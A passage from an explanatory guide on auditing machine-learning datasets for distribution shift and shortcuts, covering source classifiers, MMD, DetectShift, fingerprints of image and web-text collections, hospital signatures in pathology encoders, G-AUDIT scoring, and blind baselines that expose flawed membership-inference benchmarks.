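The second result is far more statistically significant, but its estimated difference is only a sixth as large. That difference is almost certainly real but, on this evidence, tiny. In the first result, the distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, so it makes sense to test more examples.

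Research on adapting models to new domains often reports the proxy A-distance instead, which is 2 × (1 − 2e), where e is the source classifier's error rate. This is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 2, so the two cases above have values of 0.12 and 0.02. The "A" stands for the family of sets that the chosen type of classifier can mark out, so values from a linear classifier and a deep network are not comparable, even on the same data.

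### Maximum mean discrepancy

An auditor can also compare cohorts without training a classifier. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rests on the idea that, if two cohorts have the same distribution, examples should resemble members of the other cohort as much as they resemble members of their own. A function called a kernel measures the resemblance. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

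which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For examples a₁ to a_m from one cohort and b₁ to b_n from the other, the squared MMD is

MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each example's comparison with itself. If the average resemblance is 0.60 within hospital A, 0.58 within hospital B and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.10 = 0.08. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the cohort labels many times, recomputes MMD² each time and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

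The result depends heavily on σ. A real difference can be missed if σ is so small that every example resembles only itself, or so large that all examples look alike. The usual default is the median distance between examples in the pooled data. The distances also depend on how each example is represented. Two X-rays of the same patient can be far apart in raw pixels if one is shifted slightly, so auditors generally compute MMD on a shorter summary of each image. The MMD value has no plain meaning comparable to "right 53% of the time".

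In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such methods. They altered test images of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a class, and recorded how often each method detected the change. With 100 test images, a source classifier detected 21% of the changes, while MMD detected 43% when a randomly initialised network had first compressed the images. The classifier probably did worse because half of the images were needed to train it. With 1,000 images the gap was smaller, at 51% against 61%. MMD is therefore a reasonable first choice for cohorts of a few hundred examples or fewer.

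The best method overall took the outputs of a network already trained on the task and compared each output separately between the two sets. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. This method is useful for monitoring a model after release, but an auditor who has not yet fitted a task model would need a network already trained elsewhere on similar data. All the methods often missed small changes. Even with 10,000 images, the best one detected faint noise only 10% of the time.

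The source classifier can also identify the examples it assigns to one set most confidently. When Rabanser and colleagues did this with the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many of the selected images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and comparing the training and test sixes directly gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. The difference did not seem to hurt a digit classifier, since a model need not use every difference that a test can detect.

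These are only two families of methods. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) sorts 118 methods into ten classes. Most of the methods can't take account of a label, which is a serious gap for an audit.

### Testing within each label

Suppose the two hospitals in the earlier example use identical scanners and markers, so their images have no technical differences. A source classifier could still identify the hospital with up to 90% accuracy by labelling diseased lungs "A" and healthy lungs "B", since 90% of A's patients are ill and 90% of B's are not. An auditor who saw this accuracy might look for a technical artefact that does not exist.

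Comparing the hospitals separately within each label avoids the mistake. The auditor takes 100 of A's diseased images and B's 100 diseased images, trains a source classifier on part of them and tests it on the rest, then does the same for healthy images. With identical equipment and similar patients, accuracy drops to chance. If it stays high, the images carry information about the hospital beyond the diagnosis. A model can use that information as a shortcut because the source-by-label table shows a strong link between hospital and disease.

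Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, built these comparisons into a method called DetectShift. It measures each difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over examples from the second cohort, of the logarithm of how much more likely an example is in the second cohort than in the first. A source classifier supplies the estimate, because its predicted odds that an example came from the second cohort approximate that ratio when the cohorts are equal in size. The total divergence splits in two ways:

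KL(X, Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X)

DetectShift estimates the divergences for X, Y and both together, and gets the other two by subtraction. Each test then needs its own picture of what "no difference" looks like:

| Part of the data | How DetectShift estimates the difference | How it simulates "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y together | Classifier given input and label | Shuffle sources among all examples |
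| X | Classifier given the input only | Shuffle sources among all examples |
| Y | Label frequencies | Shuffle sources among all examples |
| X given Y | Total minus the part for Y | Shuffle sources only among examples with the same label |
| Y given X | Total minus the part for X | Draw new labels from a model that predicts Y from X |

With A as the first cohort and B as the second, the divergence in Y between the two hospitals is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the images don't depend on the hospital once disease status is known, the divergence in X given Y is zero and the total is also 1.76. Any excess over 1.76 arises because images of diseased or healthy patients differ between the two hospitals.

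Maia Polo and colleagues tested this separation by dividing image and review datasets so that only the label frequencies differed. DetectShift found differences in X, in Y and in Y given X, and correctly found none in X given Y. The researchers also compared MNIST with mixtures of MNIST and USPS, another collection of digits. The method found differences in X and in X given Y, but not in Y or in Y given X. The digits are written differently in the two collections but appear in similar proportions, so a model could recognise which collection an image came from, but this would not help it name the digit.

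The test for Y given X is the least reliable of the five, because its false-alarm rate stays near the intended level only if the model that draws the new labels is accurate. A difference in X given Y needs interpretation because it may have a medical cause. For example, diseased patients at one hospital may be sicker than those at another.

Sources cannot be compared within a label if each source supplies only one label, as in the COVID-19 datasets built from separate collections of positive and negative cases.

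### What gives large photo collections away

Torralba and Efros's "Name That Dataset" test is a source classifier with more than two cohorts. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reports 84.7% accuracy on three collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp, with a million training images from each. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4% on the same task, where chance is 33.3%. A network with 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% of the usual size, reached 72.4%. Looking through a dataset by hand can therefore miss differences that a very small network detects.

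The network was also tested on all 20 possible sets of three collections out of the six, and its accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them. Its accuracy on the other four was between 62.8% and 72.1%. These are the four sets that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on the web archive Common Crawl. Collections with a common source are evidently harder to tell apart, though still far from identical.

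In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what distinguishes images in YFCC, CC and DataComp. They removed all but one kind of information from the images, trained a new classifier on what remained, and measured how accurately it identified the dataset each image came from.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
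| Fine detail only (high frequencies, no colour) | 79.2% |
| A reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Broad structure only (low frequencies, no colour) | 70.4% |
| A map showing the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects inside | 61.9% |
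| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The percentages can't be added up as shares of the difference between the collections, since an outline and a caption can both reveal that a picture shows a crowd. A caption carries no compression traces or camera noise, so an accuracy of 63.8% from captions means that the collections show different things. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp towards digital graphics. YFCC's pictures are also darker. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers cut the images into 16-by-16-pixel squares and shuffled them, so local texture also helps to tell the collections apart.

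If a source classifier succeeds, an auditor can use the same procedure to look for the reason. If accuracy collapses once every image has the same average colour, the cause is probably the camera or the lighting. No single correction would work for these three collections, because a classifier can do better than chance using nearly any kind of information. Generating new images does not remove the difference either. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each collection, and a classifier trained on the generated images could still tell which generator had made a new image 77.6% of the time.

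### Web text

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) ran the test on text collections used to train language models. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. A small language model still correctly identified which of the three a single passage came from 74.8% of the time. It distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 87.4% accuracy, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.75. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 63%.

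Formatting accounts for part of this. Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4% after Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar layout. Vocabulary also contributes, since a classifier that received only word counts reached 63.5%. Accuracy fell to 83.2% when another model rewrote every passage but kept the format, and to 66.0% when the rewriting also removed most of the formatting. Some causes are trivial. The text-extraction tool used for another collection, DCLM-Baseline, often puts a blank line between sentences, which makes its passages easy to recognise.

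The differences between these collections affect how well a model transfers, although they are not shortcuts in themselves because the collections have no task labels. Mansour and Heckel measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On FineWeb, perplexity was 34.4 for a model trained on FineWeb and 39.2 for one trained on C4. The differences also carry over into the text that trained models generate. A classifier identified the source of original passages from three collections 89.8% of the time. On passages generated by models trained on those collections, its accuracy was 89.2%.

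A source classifier can understate a difference in proportions. If one dataset is 60% news and 40% fiction, and the other is 40% news and 60% fiction, even a classifier that always recognises news can't identify the right dataset more than 60% of the time, because both contain both kinds of text. Mansour and Heckel note this limitation. An auditor who expects such a mixture should compare the proportions directly.

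### Hospital signatures in pretrained encoders

Many developers now use a pretrained encoder instead of training a network from raw images. The encoder turns each image into a vector of numbers called a representation, and the developers fit a small task model to these vectors. If the encoder groups images by hospital, every task model built on it receives vectors from which the hospital is easy to identify. An auditor can check for this grouping with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the hospital from the representation.

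Researchers have studied the problem most closely in pathology, where laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each tissue slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the result. Methods that even out stain colours still left the AUC above 0.85 for every cancer. Tumour stage also varied between hospitals for all six cancers, so a model could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting stage.

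An encoder can pick up these signatures without any training on tissue. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. The institution could be identified 70% of the time from the representations of a network trained on everyday objects. This rose to more than 86% for a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types on TCGA, perhaps because the institution helped to predict the cancer type.

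Pathology foundation models, which are encoders pretrained on very large numbers of tissue images, might have been expected to do better. But Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that hospital signatures still dominated the distances between representations, even after stain correction. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and computed a robustness index:

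R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a linear classifier could predict the centre from its representations with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. The signatures also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues checked the origin of the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to assign patches to the wrong cancer. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

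Even an encoder that produced random numbers would score about 1 on this index in the dataset that de Jong and colleagues used, because two patches picked at random are exactly as likely to share a cancer type as a centre. The index measures which of the two factors influences the representation more, so it has to be read together with the accuracy for each.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), a later and larger study in *Nature Communications*, introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that helped develop it, all 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be predicted from their representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the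 model had associated with healthy tissue. On PathoROB's version of the index, 1 means full robustness, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores in this work ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

Newer work has raised these scores. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training of ten encoders raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved results on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, with final scores close to 0.9 regardless of the starting score. A higher index means that a patch's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital less often. A linear probe might still recover the hospital, so an auditor using one of the improved encoders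 should run the probe anyway.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested what happens when a task model uses such representations. From four datasets with two hospitals and two diagnoses each, they chose training slides so that Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They kept the number of training slides constant, and hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test set. For most combinations of encoder and task model, balanced accuracy fell substantially as V rose. Since only the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training set had changed, the fall shows that the task models were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

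CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders whose representations grouped slides least by hospital, performed well on a breast cancer dataset even when the link was strong. But on another dataset, CAMELYON16, KEEP's balanced accuracy averaged 54.8% over all values of V with one of the two types of task model, which was barely above chance and the lowest of the six encoders. That average depends on both sensitivity to the hospital and general performance on the task, so KEEP may simply be bad at finding the small tumours in those slides. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, lowered average balanced accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, task model and dataset.

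## Ranking recorded attributes by shortcut risk

Besides the hospital, a medical dataset may record the patient's age and sex, the scanner, the year and the size of the original image. Small networks could probably recover several of these from the images, so an auditor with limited time has to decide which to investigate first.

An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can read it from the input. The serial numbers in CMMD predict the label, but a network that receives only pixels cannot read them. Such a network can detect a difference in scanners between hospitals, but the difference does not predict the label if the hospitals have equal rates of disease. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin cancer dataset in which both conditions held. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, and the other was a general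 practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly placed a ruler beside the skin lesion. A network could use these differences to predict cancer in the dataset, but they would not help it do so in a photograph a patient took with a smartphone.

### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

Drenkow and colleagues, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, turned the two conditions into a procedure called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published it, as ICT Health reports. Utility measures how much an attribute A tells you about the label Y, and detectability measures how well a model can recover A from the input X. The procedure has five steps:

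1. Compute the mutual information between A and Y, and adjust it for chance. This is the utility.
2. Divide the dataset into several parts, or folds.
3. For each fold, train a network on all the other folds to predict A from X, and record its predictions for the fold it did not see.
4. Put the predictions for all folds together and compute the adjusted mutual information between the predicted and the true values of A. This is the detectability.
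5. Plot every attribute as a point, with utility on one axis and detectability on the other.

Attributes with high values on both axes deserve attention first. Each example gets a prediction from a network that did not train on it, so the audit covers the whole dataset and not just a test split. The auditor first bins the values of numerical attributes, such as into five-year age bands.

The adjustment for chance matters because mutual information, like Cramér's V, is too high when an attribute has many rare values. In the earlier example of 500 annotators who label at random, it is about 0.22 bits instead of zero. The usual correction is

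adjusted MI = (MI − MI expected by chance) / (maximum MI − MI expected by chance)

where the maximum depends on the entropies of the two variables. The result is about 0 for the random annotators and 1 for an attribute that matches the label perfectly. In the two-hospital example, the hospital has a utility of 0.53.

### Experiments with inserted artifacts

G-AUDIT grew out of an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested that method in *Data AUDIT* by adding artifacts to skin images, so they knew exactly how visible each artifact was and how closely it followed the label. The images came from HAM10000, which has 10,015 images from two sites. The researchers removed repeated images of the same lesion, which left 7,387. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

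In one experiment they heavily compressed 1,000 of the images and made the compression increasingly common among malignant lesions. They then tested the task models on images with the opposite pattern, where every benign lesion had the compression artifact and no malignant one did. As the artifact's utility in the training data rose, the AUC on these test images quickly fell below 0.5, meaning the models tended to rank benign lesions above malignant ones.

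In another experiment, the researchers left the images unchanged but gave each one a made-up attribute, an "invisible artifact", that was more common among malignant lesions. Networks trained to predict this attribute did much better than chance once its link with malignancy was reasonably strong. They could only have done this by recognising malignancy and guessing the attribute from it. A source classifier can do the same when hospitals differ in their rates of disease.

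To remove this effect, Pavlak and colleagues measured detectability as conditional mutual information, which is the information that the predictions carry about A among examples with the same label:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Here Â is the predicted value of A. They compared the result with values from shuffled data, in which A was linked to the predictions only through the label. For the invisible artifact, the conditional mutual information was indistinguishable from zero.

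The correction reduced sensitivity only slightly. When the researchers added random noise that had no link to the label, the method gave a detectability of 0.997 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.01, where a network could distinguish noisy from clean images with an AUC of only 0.71, detectability was 0.05, but the shuffling test still detected the noise. At 0.001, neither the network nor the test reliably detected it.

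They also tried 36 combinations of artifact and strength of link, and the test identified the artifact as visible in 32. The other four all involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the task models' AUC. Artifacts with higher utility tended to cause larger falls in AUC. Among artifacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones did more harm, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 at the five levels tested. These results are the best evidence that utility and detectability together predict damage, but they come from artifacts that researchers inserted into one dataset.

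### When to hold the label fixed

When the label affects the input, as when a skin cancer changes how the skin looks, an auditor should control for the label by comparing only examples that share it. Otherwise the network may be able to predict the attribute from signs of the disease, as it did with the invisible artifact.

The opposite holds when the input describes causes of the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of death in hospital, which can follow from either an injury or a disease. Suppose that, of 400 patients, 100 have both the injury and the disease, 100 have only the injury, 100 have only the disease, and 100 have neither. For simplicity, assume that everyone with at least one condition dies and everyone else survives.

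| | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with a wound | 100 | 100 |
| All patients without a wound | 100 | 100 |
| Dead patients with a wound | 100 | 100 |
| Dead patients without a wound | 100 | 0 |

Among all 400 patients, having the disease is unrelated to having a wound. But among the 300 who died, anyone without the disease must have had a wound. A network trained only on these patients could predict wounds from signs of disease, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the wound had left a trace in the disease data. Statisticians call a common effect of two causes, such as death here, a collider. For such tasks, G-AUDIT leaves the label out of the calculation.

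When the label does affect the input, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each label, then pool all the predictions to compute a single mutual information. Data AUDIT instead computes the mutual information within each label and then averages. As described, pooling can produce a positive score that comes only from the correlation between the label and the attribute. Suppose two hospitals use identical equipment, but 90% of diseased patients come from A and 90% of healthy patients come from B. The network trained on diseased patients does best by always answering "A", and the one trained on healthy patients by always answering "B". Neither has learned anything about the hospital from the images, yet the pooled answers are right 90% of the time, which gives a detectability of 0.53. Data AUDIT's method gives the correct answer of zero. Training on equal numbers from each hospital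 within each label also helps.

This leak can raise an attribute's detectability only by about as much as the attribute's utility, so an attribute with low utility and high detectability must have left a real trace in the input.

Both versions fail when source and label match perfectly, as in the COVID-19 datasets. Data AUDIT's conditional mutual information is then zero even if the source is obvious from the image, while the pooled version gives a detectability of 1 even if the images contain no trace of the source. Pavlak and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their detectability scores fell as utility rose. An auditor should therefore check the source-by-label table before trusting either score.

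### Calibration with a synthetic attribute

A utility of 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing what it could do to a model. G-AUDIT has an optional calibration that translates utility into a possible loss of AUC. The auditor adds an artificial attribute that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The attribute matches the label exactly at first, and the auditor then weakens the link by flipping it in a random share of the examples. In a dataset with equal numbers of each label, flipping the attribute in 10% of examples lowers the utility to 0.53, and flipping it in 37% lowers the utility to about 0.05. At that level, a guess based only on the artificial attribute would still be right 63% of the time.

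At each level, the auditor trains a task model and tests it on two test sets. In the first, the watermark has the same relation to the label as in the training data. In the second, the relation is completely reversed, so every healthy patient has the watermark and no diseased patient does. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the estimated loss for any real attribute with the same utility.

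This is a worst case because a network can always detect the watermark, while a real attribute may leave only a faint trace, and because new data seldom reverse a relationship completely. At a new site where hospital markers are unrelated to disease, the AUC of the two-hospital rule would fall from 0.90 to 0.5. In a fully reversed test it would fall to 0, which more than doubles the apparent loss, from 0.4 to 0.9.

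Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound, and the actual harm could exceed it. The calibration covers one binary attribute at a time, whereas a real dataset may contain several shortcuts that together do more harm. Another type of network might also rely on the watermark more heavily. Unlike the other steps, calibration requires fitting task models to altered copies of the data, and it takes more computing than the rest of the audit.

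### Three audits

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to images, text and tables. For images, they used ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They grouped its diagnoses into malignant and benign, and left out images missing any attribute. Small ResNet18 networks predicted each attribute from images all resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The F1 column shows how well the networks identified each attribute's values, averaged so that every value counts equally.

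| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Year, height and width stand out on both measures. They probably matter because they reveal which camera or clinic an image came from, and resizing evidently did not remove the traces. For attributes with this much utility, calibration gave a worst-case loss of about 0.2 in AUC. The leak described above can't explain these results, because detectability far exceeds utility for all three attributes.

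The choice of measure affects the ranking. Image width is much easier to detect than sex by the chance-adjusted measure (0.865 against 0.168), but F1 makes sex look easier (0.736 against 0.510). Sex has only two values here, so guessing gives an F1 of around 0.5. Width has many values, and its F1 drops if the network confuses a few rare ones.

Age is harder to interpret. It has about two-thirds of the utility of the year, but the images contain little information about it. Age is also a genuine risk factor for skin cancer, as it is for breast cancer. Networks could partly recover skin colour, but it was uninformative about malignancy in this dataset. It is therefore an unlikely shortcut here, though some skin colours may still be under-represented.

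An attribute's rank can also differ between collections. In HAM10000, which records the data source, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin. They left age, sex and location on the body out of the ranking because these have known medical links to skin cancer.

The text audit used 5,201 passages from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins, each containing a word such as "claims" or "refuses" with ten words on either side. The task was to decide whether the word stigmatised the patient, as when a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth, or was harmless, as in "insurance claims". The task had three versions, covering a patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. The medical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in the compliance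 and appearance versions.

A model that uses the specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's patients were Black. An auditor who saw only that race and sex ranked lower might miss this. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was easier to detect than any attribute in the other tasks. That fits an earlier study of the same notes, which recovered sex from the credibility model but no other demographic attribute from any of the three models. It is unclear whether the label affects the wording of these notes or the wording affects the label, so the researchers computed detectability with and without controlling for the label, and found only small differences.

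The third audit used 34,386 patient records with 40 features from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database. The task was to predict death from data such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and use of a ventilator in the first 24 hours. Some attributes could lower an average task model's AUC by up to about 0.2, assuming they were fully detectable.

Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the table contained a negative number in its place. Use of a ventilator and of drugs such as dopamine and norepinephrine was also highly detectable. In a table like this, the model may receive an attribute directly as an input, so high detectability is less surprising than in an image, and utility matters more to the ranking.

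The researchers checked detectability against a second method on the intensive care data. They trained a task model and used a linear probe to predict each attribute from the model's representations. The two methods ranked the attributes similarly, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 across six types of audit model. Variation in the correlations did not always follow how well a model predicted death, so the researchers suggest using several models of differing complexity.

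The same check on the skin images showed a possible weakness in the audit network. It identified the place on the body with an F1 of only 0.288, while the task model's internal layers gave 0.624. The task model was a larger transformer, so the smaller audit network may have missed traces that were there to find. A low detectability score is therefore less convincing than a high one.

### What the ranking can miss

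Like any audit, G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically find problems that others had to find by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays and chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung, but it can do so only if the dataset has a column for the watermark or drain, or for something closely linked to it, such as the hospital. Their ISIC audit had no columns for rulers or ink marks. Yet one network learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignancy and gave 40% more false positives when the markings were present, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. Leaving out images with missing attributes also hides a possible shortcut, because in some datasets the missing values themselves predict the label.

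Examining attributes one at a time can also mislead. Suppose hospital A scans its diseased patients on an old machine and its healthy patients on a new one, while hospital B does the reverse. If all four groups are the same size, half the patients at each hospital and on each machine are diseased. Both attributes have a utility of zero, but together they determine the label. An auditor can catch this by adding "hospital and machine" as a combined attribute, though the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Several high-ranking attributes may also reflect a single problem, as year, height and width probably do in ISIC 2019.

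Removing the top-ranked attribute may achieve little. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models used differences in X-ray equipment and site markers to make predictions from knee X-rays. Attempts to eliminate these biases had only marginal success because the models learned other hidden patterns instead.

No fixed score separates safe attributes from dangerous ones. Drenkow and colleagues say that the values are not easily comparable across datasets, and they recommend comparing attributes within a dataset or using the calibration. Utility and detectability can also rank attributes differently. In ISIC 2019, age has more utility than skin colour but is harder to detect, and an auditor cannot tell from the plot alone which is the greater concern. Skin colour has so little utility that age is the greater concern in this case, but many cases will be closer.

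A valid medical sign can also score high on both measures. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients with dangerously low blood pressure, so a model that predicts death from its use may have learned how ill the patient is. But if some wards give the drug more readily than others, its use may also partly reveal the ward. Utility and detectability would look the same in either case, so someone who knows how the wards work has to judge which explanation is right.

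A model may not use a shortcut even when the data contains one. The ISIC audit showed that a task model's internal layers contained information about the year, but not that the model used it to predict cancer. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a classifier found a real artifact in synthetic data for reinforcement learning, but a later experiment found no measurable difference in how much the trained model relied on it. The paper recommends following a low-compute check of the data with such an experiment, where computing resources allow, before trying to remove the artifact.

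Other methods check whether a trained task model relies on a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) introduces OSCAR, which ranks the regions of an image by their importance to each of three models: the task model, a model that predicts the suspect attribute, and a reference model with less bias. Comparing the rankings shows whether the task model relies on the same regions as the attribute model, without anyone having to mark the shortcut by hand. But OSCAR combines the rankings over the whole dataset, which can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses this by looking for groups of images with different shortcuts.

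## Baselines that are denied the information the task requires

An auditor can look for shortcuts that no column records by using a blind baseline, a simple predictor that lacks the information the task should require. If it still predicts the labels well, something else in the examples reveals them. The classes are then cohorts that differ in some way unrelated to the task, and a model's benchmark score may measure only that difference.

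Researchers have used blind baselines most thoroughly in membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. This matters to authors who suspect that a company used their books, and to anyone checking whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. Methods for this task are called attacks. A typical attack measures the probability the model assigns to a text, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The text alone should not reveal whether somebody trained on it, so an attack has to query the model.

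*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which every text in the training set begins with "The quick, brown fox jumps" and no other text does. A program that searches for this phrase can identify the training texts almost perfectly without using the model, even if the model has memorized none of them.

In membership inference the label is the cohort, so a blind baseline is a source classifier. In other tasks, a blind baseline predicts the task label from an incomplete input, and its success points to a fault in the data only if the task really needs the missing information. For example, a baseline given only the patient's age does better than chance on CMMD, but this doesn't reveal a fault in the data.

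### How to build a blind baseline

The auditor chooses what information to withhold and trains a simple classifier on the rest. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) withheld the model being attacked. For several datasets they used a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. A simple classifier also makes it easier to identify the words that revealed the answer.

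A classifier that can use thousands of words will find some combination that separates any two sets of texts by accident. Das and colleagues therefore trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%, with cross-validation because some of the datasets were small. This test can still be too easy if several excerpts come from the same book, because the classifier can learn the characters' names. On BookMIA, a dataset of book excerpts, the blind classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test sets.

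Researchers should score the baseline with the same measure as the benchmark. In membership inference, this is often the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly labels, say, 1% of non-members as members, then measures the share of members it correctly identifies. Random guessing would identify 1% of members. Privacy researchers prefer this measure because confidently identifying even a few training texts is a serious leak.

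The AUC can hide such a leak. Suppose a rule identifies 8% of members with certainty and scores everything else at random. Its AUC is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54, which looks harmless. But at a 1% false-positive rate it finds 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 8.9% of the members, about nine times as many as random guessing would.

To look for differences of this kind, Das and colleagues used a greedy search:

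1. List the short runs of words or characters in part of the data.
2. For each run, divide the share of members that contain it by the share of non-members that do.
3. Select the run with the highest ratio, and repeat until the selected runs reach the permitted false-positive rate.
4. In the held-out data, call a text a member if it contains any selected run.

### Eight evaluation sets for membership inference

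A fair test of a membership inference attack needs members and non-members from the same distribution. Developers of large models seldom set aside a random sample of their data for this purpose, so researchers have collected non-members afterwards from similar sources. Das and colleagues tested eight evaluation sets built this way. Their blind baselines, which do not use the model, scored higher than the best published attack on every set.

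| Evaluation set | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
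| LAION-MI | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these wins are weaker than others, and three are by tiny margins. On BookMIA, the blind baseline scores below the best attack under the stricter split by author. That attack does not train on labelled texts, so it gains nothing from shared authors. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced Temporal Wiki and Temporal arXiv to demonstrate that a gap in time inflates scores, so a blind baseline ought to succeed on them.

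A blind baseline that narrowly beats an attack, or even narrowly loses to it, undermines the evaluation set. If the baseline reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the attack reaches 0.88, nobody can tell how much of the attack's score came from the model. The attack may have learned something from the model, but the evaluation can't show that it did.

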